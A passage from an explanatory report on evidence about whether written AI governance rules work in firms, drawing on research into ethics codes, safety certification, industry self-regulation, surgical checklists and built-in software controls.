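Knowing about a real case may have mattered more than reading the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students were not randomly assigned to follow the news, so those 19 may have been more careful to begin with. Still, an eight-person firm can find half an hour to discuss a real scandal.

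### Whether ethics staff change products

Some large companies hire people to put their codes into practice. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. They asked separately whether these people had established standard practices and whether the practices had changed any products.

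The interviewees often succeeded in adding steps to the product release procedure, standardising documentation and building tools that other teams could reuse. But Ahlawat and colleagues found "significant decoupling" between these practices and what the companies then built. Ethics staff had no authority over products, depended on support from senior leaders, and struggled to persuade colleagues to take seriously harms that had not yet happened. Product teams also had features to deliver and deadlines to meet.

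Ethics staff had more success when they could present a concern as a legal requirement or a product fault. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the startup term for the simplest product a company can release. At the firm that ranks CVs, a complaint that the software misreads foreign degrees would do well, because the customer could be missing good candidates. A complaint about how it treats career gaps might not, because the software is doing what the customer asked and there may be no law that clearly forbids it.

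These interviews are better evidence of how ethics work stalls than of how often it stalls. Ahlawat and colleagues did not count product changes, and product managers might have described the same events differently. Ethics staff may also miss some of their own influence, for example when a team drops a bad idea because it expects a difficult review.

In a small firm, the founder has the authority that these ethics staff lacked, but still has to weigh ethics against delivery dates. Some startups reported turning down business because of their principles, which suggests that some founders do put ethics first.

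### Policies and working controls in large companies

Many large companies have only partly put their AI policies into practice. *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (Network Readiness Index, 2023), by the management scholar Jacques Bughin, describes a study of more than 1,500 large companies in ten major countries. About 80% had started some form of trustworthy AI programme, but on average they used four of the ten practices on Bughin's list, and only 2% used all ten.

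Bughin also looked for a link between these practices and the financial return on AI, and found none. This is one of the few comparisons between responsible AI practices and any kind of result, but it covers only the financial return to the company. A bias test that protects rejected applicants might be worth doing even if it brought in no revenue.

Bughin (2025) found in *Doing versus saying* that social pressure led large firms to design responsible AI programmes more than to implement them, while competitive pressure had the opposite effect. Bughin also found that firms with better data, better AI systems and more skilled staff got further. If the same is true of small firms, a firm whose customer merely wants to see a policy may only write one, but it could test its AI if the customer might otherwise buy from a better-tested competitor.

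A larger and more recent dataset seems to show the same gap between what companies announce and what they do. The AI Company Data Initiative collects information on how companies govern AI. Its first results, which cover 2,972 companies, appear in *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026).

| What the company reports having | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
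| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Alignment with a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Far fewer companies reported day-to-day controls than reported a strategy. Only 28.7% of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment also reported a policy on human oversight, so most did not say who would step in if an assessment found a problem.

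However, the data came mainly from companies' published annual reports, policies and websites. A language model read these and recorded a practice only where the text clearly stated it. Analysts checked at least 10% of the results, and companies could correct or add to their entries. Companies have much more reason to tell investors about their AI strategy than about their model register, so some of the drop from 43.7% to 2.7% probably reflects what they choose to publicise.

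Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO write that 72% of companies "do not report" conducting an impact assessment. Thomson Reuters later published an article saying that 72% "conduct no" assessments. As with New York's missing bias audits, the lack of a report doesn't show that a company did no assessment.

The initiative deliberately selected large companies. Its "small-cap" group consists of companies with a stock market value below $2 billion, most of which would be far larger than a firm of twelve people. Even within this sample, 16.4% of companies worth $50 billion or more reported an independent resource for AI ethics, compared with 6% of the smallest.

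### Data breaches and missing policies

Data breaches are a real outcome, and may be the most serious one for a small firm that handles health details or CVs. The best-known figures come from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors and analyses. The latest edition covers 602 organisations worldwide that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). More than 20% of them reported a breach aimed at an AI model or application.

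Sixty-eight percent of these organisations had no AI policy in place. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) breaks this down into 35% with no policy at all and 33% still writing one. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the figure can't show whether organisations with a policy suffer fewer breaches.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have a breach in a given year and, as in the study, 68 of those 100 have no policy. Whether policies seem to help then depends on how many of the other 900 firms have no policy.

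| Share of the 900 unbreached firms with no policy | Breach rate without a policy | Breach rate with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 7% |
| 68% | 10% | 10% |
| 85% | 8% | 19% |

The 68% is the same in every row, but in the top row firms with a policy have half as many breaches as firms without one, and in the bottom row they have more than twice as many.

Figures from elsewhere don't settle which row is closest to the truth. In the British government's survey, 78% of medium-sized businesses that used AI lacked a formal AI policy, as did 44% of large ones. The 68% for breached organisations falls between the two, so those organisations might be quite ordinary. But IBM's study covers many countries, and its sample was not random. Its researchers believe the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security and privacy programmes.

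The share of organisations with a finished policy fell from 37% in the 2025 edition to 32% in 2026. Each edition covers a different group of organisations, so the fall doesn't mean that organisations were abandoning their policies.

IBM's figures on access controls, which limit who can use an AI model and its data, are more informative because they allow a rough comparison between organisations with and without an AI-related breach. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the share of organisations with such a breach that lacked proper controls as 92%, and the share of all organisations in the sample that used them as 40%. If both figures measure the same thing, and 21% of the sample had an AI-related breach, about 52% of the remaining organisations lacked access controls, much lower than the 92% among those with a breach.

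It is also plausible that access controls prevent more intrusions than a document does. But hindsight could explain some of the difference, because an investigator is likely to judge the controls not "proper" after a successful attack, and nobody examines a system that was never attacked as closely. Organisations with weak access controls may also have other security weaknesses.

IBM has sometimes claimed more than its data support. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* stated that a lack of governance was "driving up breach costs". ComplexDiscovery points out that the 2026 study looks at each factor separately and does not establish causes. IBM also sells the kind of security products that its findings favour.

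### Staff who use unapproved tools

A policy can fail because staff ignore it. ComplexDiscovery reports that 43% of organisations in IBM's 2026 sample had a security incident involving "shadow AI" (the use of AI tools without an employer's approval), up from 20% the year before.

This is weaker evidence that staff work around policies than it appears. If an employer has never approved any AI tool, a worker who pastes a complaint into a chatbot is using an unapproved tool without breaking a rule. Only 32% of the sample had a finished policy, so even if all of those organisations had a shadow AI incident, at least another 11% of the sample had one without a finished policy for staff to work around.

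Few organisations check whether staff follow a policy either. In the previous edition, only 34% of those with an AI policy regularly audited for unapproved AI, which is one way to check, according to IBM (2025).

An audit in a small firm can be simple. ComplexDiscovery suggests checking expense claims for unbudgeted AI subscriptions, which an office manager could do in an hour. That would miss free accounts and AI use on private phones. In a firm of twelve, asking people which tools they use might reveal more, provided they don't expect to get into trouble for their answers.

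### Three biases in comparisons between firms

Comparing firms with and without written AI rules would give better evidence than studying only breached organisations. The comparison could still mislead, because firms that adopt rules may differ in other ways from those that don't, including how many problems they notice and what they tell researchers.

Better-run firms are more likely to adopt rules. Bughin found that companies with better data and more skilled staff had made more progress on responsible AI, and those advantages probably reduce errors on their own. A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has also shown that it can pay for an audit and finish a long project. If certified firms made fewer mistakes, the standard might be the reason, or they might have done so without it. This bias makes written rules look more effective than they are.

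Firms that keep records also notice more of their own mistakes. Suppose staff at the booking-software firm send health details to an outside chatbot 20 times a year, and someone notices twice. The firm then writes its rule and starts sampling chats. The mistakes fall to 12 a year, but the office manager now catches six of them. Recorded mistakes have tripled, although the actual number has fallen by 40%. A researcher relying on these records would conclude that the rule had made things worse.

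Finally, firms usually report on themselves. The consulting firm BCG (2021) surveyed senior executives at more than 1,000 large organisations and judged that 55% of respondents had overestimated how mature their responsible AI programmes were. Respondents may have written the policy themselves, may not know what staff do with it, or may want the company to look good.

Self-reported benefits have the same weakness. EY, an accounting and consulting firm that, like BCG, sells advice on responsible AI, surveyed large corporations on the subject. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that 81% of respondents said their company had become more innovative and 54% that its revenue had grown. Nearly all the companies also reported financial losses from problems such as compliance failures and biased outputs. An executive can't easily separate revenue growth due to responsible AI from growth due to using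 AI at all or to a good year.

These biases don't cancel out predictably. The advantages of well-run firms make written rules look more effective than they are, better detection makes them look less effective, and self-reporting can do either. If a study finds no difference between firms with and without rules, the rules may be useful but better detection has hidden their benefits, or they may be useless but in place at well-run firms.

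### What a fairer test would need

Researchers could reduce these problems by choosing at random which firms adopt the rule first, so that well-run firms are equally likely to end up in either group. The same outsider would need to count mistakes in both groups, using one definition of a mistake. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) names the lack of standardised metrics as an obstacle to judging progress on responsible AI.

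A single small firm can't run this test on itself. In the earlier example, a rule about pasting messages cuts the rate of mistakes from one in 100 to one in 200. A researcher would need to check about 4,700 messages without the rule and another 4,700 with it to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. At six messages a week, the booking-software firm would take 15 years to produce each set.

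If 100 similar firms took part and half, chosen at random, adopted the rule, each half would produce 4,700 messages in about 16 weeks. The study would need somewhat longer because messages from the same firm tend to resemble one another. An industry association or a software supplier with many small customers could organise it. The outsider should also check whether staff have moved to tools that the rule doesn't mention. Otherwise, a firm could record fewer mistakes only because people had started pasting messages into a chatbot on their own phones.

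The CV firm would be harder to study because nobody knows how well rejected applicants would have done the job. An outsider could alter the employment dates on CVs and compare their scores before and after the firm adopts a rule on career gaps. But employers would still decide whom to hire, so a change in scores might not lead to more people with gaps getting jobs.

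## Evidence from company ethics codes, certified management systems and checklists

Researchers have studied written rules for much longer in other fields than in AI. Since the 1970s they have compared companies with and without ethics codes, and later workplaces with and without safety certificates and hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist. Unlike most research on AI governance, the best of these studies have a comparison group and an outcome, such as injuries or deaths, that is recorded whether or not the organisation has a policy.

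Small firms that use or build AI differ from factories and hospitals in ways that could weaken or reverse the results.

### Ethics codes with and without enforcement

*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies of whether company codes work. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

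A count like this can't settle the question, partly because the studies measured different things. Some treated a code as a statement of values and others as a set of specific rules. Some examined whether codes reduced fraud, others whether they improved the company's reputation. One study of codes and workplace diversity never checked whether the codes mentioned diversity.

Results also varied with the research method. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions of what happened in practice, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. In one survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their company's code. Only four studies used fairly objective data. One, by Mathews, examined civil actions that federal regulators had brought against 485 American manufacturers, and found a slight effect of codes that could have been due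 to chance. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that a company may write a code because it faces legal trouble, which would hide any benefit of the code.

Following one company over time avoids that problem but creates others. Six months after Amsterdam's Schiphol airport introduced a code, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. The airport may have changed other things in those months, and early results can flatter a code because enthusiasm often fades. (Kaptein co-wrote the Schiphol study and, as a director at KPMG, had helped more than 40 companies develop codes, so the unflattering parts of the review are the more convincing ones.)

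A meta-analysis can give better evidence than a count of studies because it pools their results statistically. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) covered about 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work and separated having a code from enforcing it. Having a code had no detectable link with unethical choices, but strong enforcement was associated with fewer of them. A small sample could explain the null result in the experiment with the ACM's code of ethics, but it is a less plausible explanation for a null result pooled from many studies.

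The finding on enforcement is less secure. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study, cautions that it rests on a limited number of studies. The later study also found that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, which suggests that penalties may not mainly restrain the careless.

Kaptein's *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) examined whether a company has a code, what the code contains, how often and how well the company communicates it, and whether senior and local managers make it part of the organisation. Together, these factors explained 32% of the unethical behaviour that people observed. Having a code explained very little by itself, and in some conditions codes were counterproductive. A lack of other support may be one such condition. In a 1994 American survey, codes had a negative effect on employees' perceptions of ethical behaviour when nothing else supported them, but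 a positive effect when the company also had ethics training and an ethics office.

Two of the experiments in the 2008 review are relevant to a firm with one boss. In the first, by Ford and colleagues (1982), participants imagined that their boss had miscalculated, so that a project that would only break even looked highly profitable. The boss wanted them to sign the wrong version and destroy the correct figures. Half learned that the company's code promised amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior, and the other half learned that the code didn't cover the subject. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes don't really work, but Kaptein and Schwartz think the experiment shows only that a manager has more influence than a code. The amnesty tested here would not apply at the eight-person firm that ranks CVs, because its boss has no superior.

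In the other experiment, Hegarty and Sims (1979) had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks in a marketing exercise. Students who had received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention ethics. In the ACM experiment, adding a code to a message of this kind had no detectable further effect. The two experiments used different tasks, but their results are consistent with a clear statement from a founder having most of the effect that a page of principles can have.

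The research on codes is less informative about specific rules. Kaptein and Schwartz define a business code as a formal document that covers several issues, excluding documents about only one, such as private use of the internet. A document that only told staff which chatbots they could use would therefore not have counted. They also found no study that linked a code's effect to how the company developed it, so the common advice to let staff help write the rules had no direct support from this literature in 2008.

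A small firm can easily enforce its rules on staff, as the booking-software firm does with its quarterly sample of chats. It is much harder to enforce them on the founder, who is also the enforcer and may gain from breaking them.

### Safety certificates and the firms that choose them

ISO/IEC 42001 is related to older certifiable management standards, including ISO 9001 for quality and OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, for health and safety at work. OHSAS 18001 required certain processes but no particular injury rate, much as ISO/IEC 42001 requires no particular level of fairness. OHSAS 18001 is therefore a good test of whether certifying a firm's processes is related to its results.

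The main difficulty is that firms choose whether to get certified. In an invented example, a researcher counts injuries in two groups of workshops before and after one group gets certified.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops that got certified | 8 | 6 |
| Workshops that did not | 10 | 9 |
| Gap | 2 | 3 |

Comparing the change in injuries at certified workshops with the change at uncertified ones, a method called difference-in-differences, gives an estimated effect of one fewer injury. Certified workshops had three fewer injuries than uncertified ones in the second year, but they already had two fewer before certification because safer workshops were more likely to apply. Injuries fell by two at certified workshops over the period, but they also fell by one at uncertified workshops.

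Researchers often combine this with matching, which compares each certified workshop with uncertified ones that are similar in features such as industry, size and past injuries. Neither method can separate the effect of certification from the effect of another change made at the same time. If a new manager who cares about safety applies for the certificate and also buys better machine guards, the estimated effect of certification will include the effect of the guards.

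*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001 using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than the matched companies that didn't. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

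ISO 9001 is mainly about giving customers consistent quality, so it makes sense that its effect on sales was clearer than its effect on injuries. The same could be true of an AI certificate. If the CV firm gets one to answer the logistics company's questionnaire faster, it may win more business without treating applicants any more fairly.

The best American evidence on a standard aimed directly at the harm it is meant to prevent comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which combined certifiers' records with official injury data for 1995 to 2016. Workplaces that later obtained OHSAS 18001 certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that certification then cut the number of cases by a further 20%.

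LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast interview with the chair of ISO's committee on workplace safety, describes an earlier version of this study. It used just over 1,300 certifications from ten certifiers. Each additional injury or illness lowered the odds that a workplace would get certified in the next two years by 21%, and each more serious case, involving lost time, lowered them by 36%. The interview also mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which firms seeking certification had worse injury records than others. Firms may therefore seek a certificate because they are already good at safety or because they have a problem, and a researcher can't assume which. (LRQA itself sells certification.)

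A Danish study from the same year contradicts the American estimate. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that got certified with 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't. The risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower in the certified group two years before certification, and the gap was practically the same, at 15%, three years after. The study also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

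If certification had reduced severe accidents by a further 20%, the Danish gap would have grown from 14% to about 31%, which is above the study's margin of error for the third year (3% to 25%). An effect of that size is therefore unlikely for severe accidents in Denmark, although the results don't completely exclude it because the starting figure was also uncertain.

The two studies may still be partly compatible. Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that the Danish workplaces might have improved while preparing for the audit, in which case the standard would have helped before certification. Conditions inside firms may also have differed. *Making occupational health and safety management systems ‘work’* (2020), a review of research on OHSAS 18001, concludes that such systems succeed only with certain combinations of circumstances and ways of working.

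Simple comparisons can't show whether certification prevents accidents or safer companies are more likely to get certified. Accredia's *The effectiveness of accredited certifications for occupational health and safety management systems* (2024), which the Italian accreditation body produced with the state accident insurer, reports an accident rate 22.6% lower at certified companies, but either explanation could account for that gap. The difference matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to pay for an audit, though it may not matter to a customer choosing a supplier, since the certified one is probably safer either way.

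The evidence is stronger for inspections that firms do not request. *OSHA Inspections* (2012), an article about research by Levine and Toffel, reports on workplaces that American safety officials had picked at random. Injury rates fell by 9.4% compared with uninspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no sign of a cost to the companies. Because the selection was random, careful firms could not select themselves into the inspected group. Such an inspector can also order a fine, whereas a certifier can only withhold a certificate that the firm chose to seek. By contrast, when New York's regulator reviewed AI hiring tools, it looked only at companies that had already published an audit.

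These results suggest that a process certificate can be associated with fewer injuries even if it sets no limit on them. But workplace injuries are hard to miss, so firms can record them, review them and correct their causes. The CV firm could follow the same steps perfectly for years without receiving a report from a rejected applicant.

The published effects are also averages over many workplaces. After a 20% reduction, a ten-person workshop that had one injury every five years would have one about every six years and three months. The owner would never notice the difference and would have to trust the research. An owner considering ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable research.

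### The chemical industry's promise to regulate itself

Pollution resembles many AI harms more closely than workplace injuries do, because it mostly harms people outside the company. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a programme that committed member companies to guiding principles and six codes of management practice on subjects such as pollution prevention and process safety. Members assessed their own progress, and in its early years the programme had no outside audit and no explicit penalties for falling short.

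King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used official records of toxic emissions to compare the plants of Responsible Care members with those of other chemical companies, allowing for differences in size and industry. They found no evidence that the program had sped up its members' improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

The programme was codified practice, far more detailed than a page of principles. According to King and Lenox, its weakness was that a company could join, enjoy the better reputation and leave the work to others. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, add that such programmes can attract the heavier polluters when they lack explicit sanctions. The American safety certificates, by contrast, attracted the better performers.

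Later research on Responsible Care had mixed results. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a method meant to account for unmeasured reasons for joining, and estimated that members' plants had about 16% more toxic pollution than equivalent non-member plants between 1988 and 2001. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents at plants by more than two thirds.

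Lack of sanctions alone can't explain why the same programme would fail on pollution and succeed on accidents. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions drift off the site. Accidents can also kill neighbours, as Bhopal showed, so the distinction isn't perfect, and both estimates depend on statistical assumptions about why companies joined. Still, the contrast suggests that codified AI practice without outside enforcement may work well on faults that embarrass the firm and poorly on harms that only outsiders suffer. The startup whose developers valued logs that helped them find bugs more than documents for auditors showed a similar pattern on a small scale.

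The trade association later made independent certification a condition of membership. A small AI firm could commission an outside review for the same reason, but the review would impose much less discipline than random inspections if the firm chose the reviewer, paid the fee and could keep the result private. A cheaper option is for the firm to commit, in its contract with the logistics company, to sharing the bias test results every year, including bad ones. The logistics company would then have a reason to notice if the testing stopped.

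### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Checklists are the easiest form of codified practice for a small firm to copy. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that the patient has had antibiotics if needed, and that no sponge is missing.

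Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from the United States to Tanzania. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined 101 hospitals in the province, where the government required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. Both studies compared patients treated before and after their hospitals adopted a checklist.

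| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% (could be chance) |
| Complications before and after | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% (could be chance) |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study and by about 8% in the second, though the 8% fall may have been due to chance.

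One explanation is that many surgical teams in Ontario didn't really use the checklist. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial published with the study. Ontario's hospitals reported that they used it in nearly every operation, but such reports can be badly wrong. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed 100% compliance. On average, staff carried out four of the 13 checks the researchers looked for, and no team carried out all 13.

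Another explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so any other improvement during the year would have looked like an effect of the checklist, and staff knew that researchers were watching. Much of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer settings. In the four in richer settings, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance, although complications clearly fell there too.

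Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent, and Urbach and colleagues compared periods of only three months before and after the change. Their results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a fifth in the odds of death to a very small increase. This is good evidence that the mandate did not halve deaths, but it is weaker evidence that the mandate had no effect.

Later studies favour the first explanation, at least in part. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) describes a trial at two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, so that departments still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. The fall in complications is hard to explain if the checklist itself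 has no effect.

In South Carolina, hospitals could volunteer for a programme that helped surgical teams adapt the checklist and learn to use it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes and colleagues, 2017) found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme. At the state's other 44 hospitals, they went from 3.50% to 3.71%. But the 14 hospitals had chosen to join and had finished the programme, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparisons between certified and uncertified workplaces.

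Staff involvement best distinguishes the successful checklist programmes from Ontario's. In the first eight hospitals, a local team introduced the checklist and taught colleagues how to use it, and in South Carolina teams adapted it to their own work. In Ontario, the pressure came from a published compliance figure, which a hospital could raise by ticking boxes. This complicates the lesson from ethics codes, where enforcement seemed to be what mattered. Enforcement helps when the enforcer can observe the relevant behaviour, but checking only a form may produce only paperwork.

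A small AI firm is well placed to involve its staff. Before each release, the CV firm's eight people could spend five minutes answering a few questions aloud: whose CVs did we test, what changed in the scores, and is anyone uneasy about this version? The last question might prompt the programmer to mention career gaps without starting an argument. A checklist can make people take useful steps more reliably, but nobody yet has a list of steps known to make CV rankings fair. Surgeons, by contrast, had good evidence before their checklist existed that antibiotics given in time prevent infections.

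Surgical teams also get feedback that the CV firm's staff don't. A team that forgets the antibiotics may see an infection within days. If the firm's staff rush through the questions every Friday, nothing visible will happen, so they are more likely to end up filling in the checklist without thinking about it.

### Rules built into the tool

Research on workplace safety also examines engineering controls, which studies of codes and certificates tend to leave out. An example is a guard that stops a saw when a hand comes near, as opposed to a sign telling people to keep their hands away. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies, including 16 randomised trials, found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did. Enforcement appeared to work more consistently, though with smaller effects. Efforts to improve staff attitudes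 and communication had more modest results, measured over a short time.

A small firm can often do something similar with AI. The booking-software firm could have its own program remove names and phone numbers before any text reaches the chatbot, so that support workers would not have to remember to do it. The CV firm could automatically block a release if its test shows that altering employment dates changes scores by more than an agreed amount. Either control might take a programmer a day or two and would not require a committee.

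The comparison with a saw guard is also limited because a software filter has to interpret text. A filter for health details might remove "diabetes" but miss "I've got a toothache". Staff may also check less carefully once they believe the software is checking for them. If a test blocks a profitable release, the founder can switch it off more quickly than anyone can remove a steel guard, so it would help if the program emailed all eight people whenever somebody switched off a test.

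The firm can also use the automatic test to record each month how many test CVs lose points for a career gap. This count measures the software's behaviour rather than whether someone completed a form.
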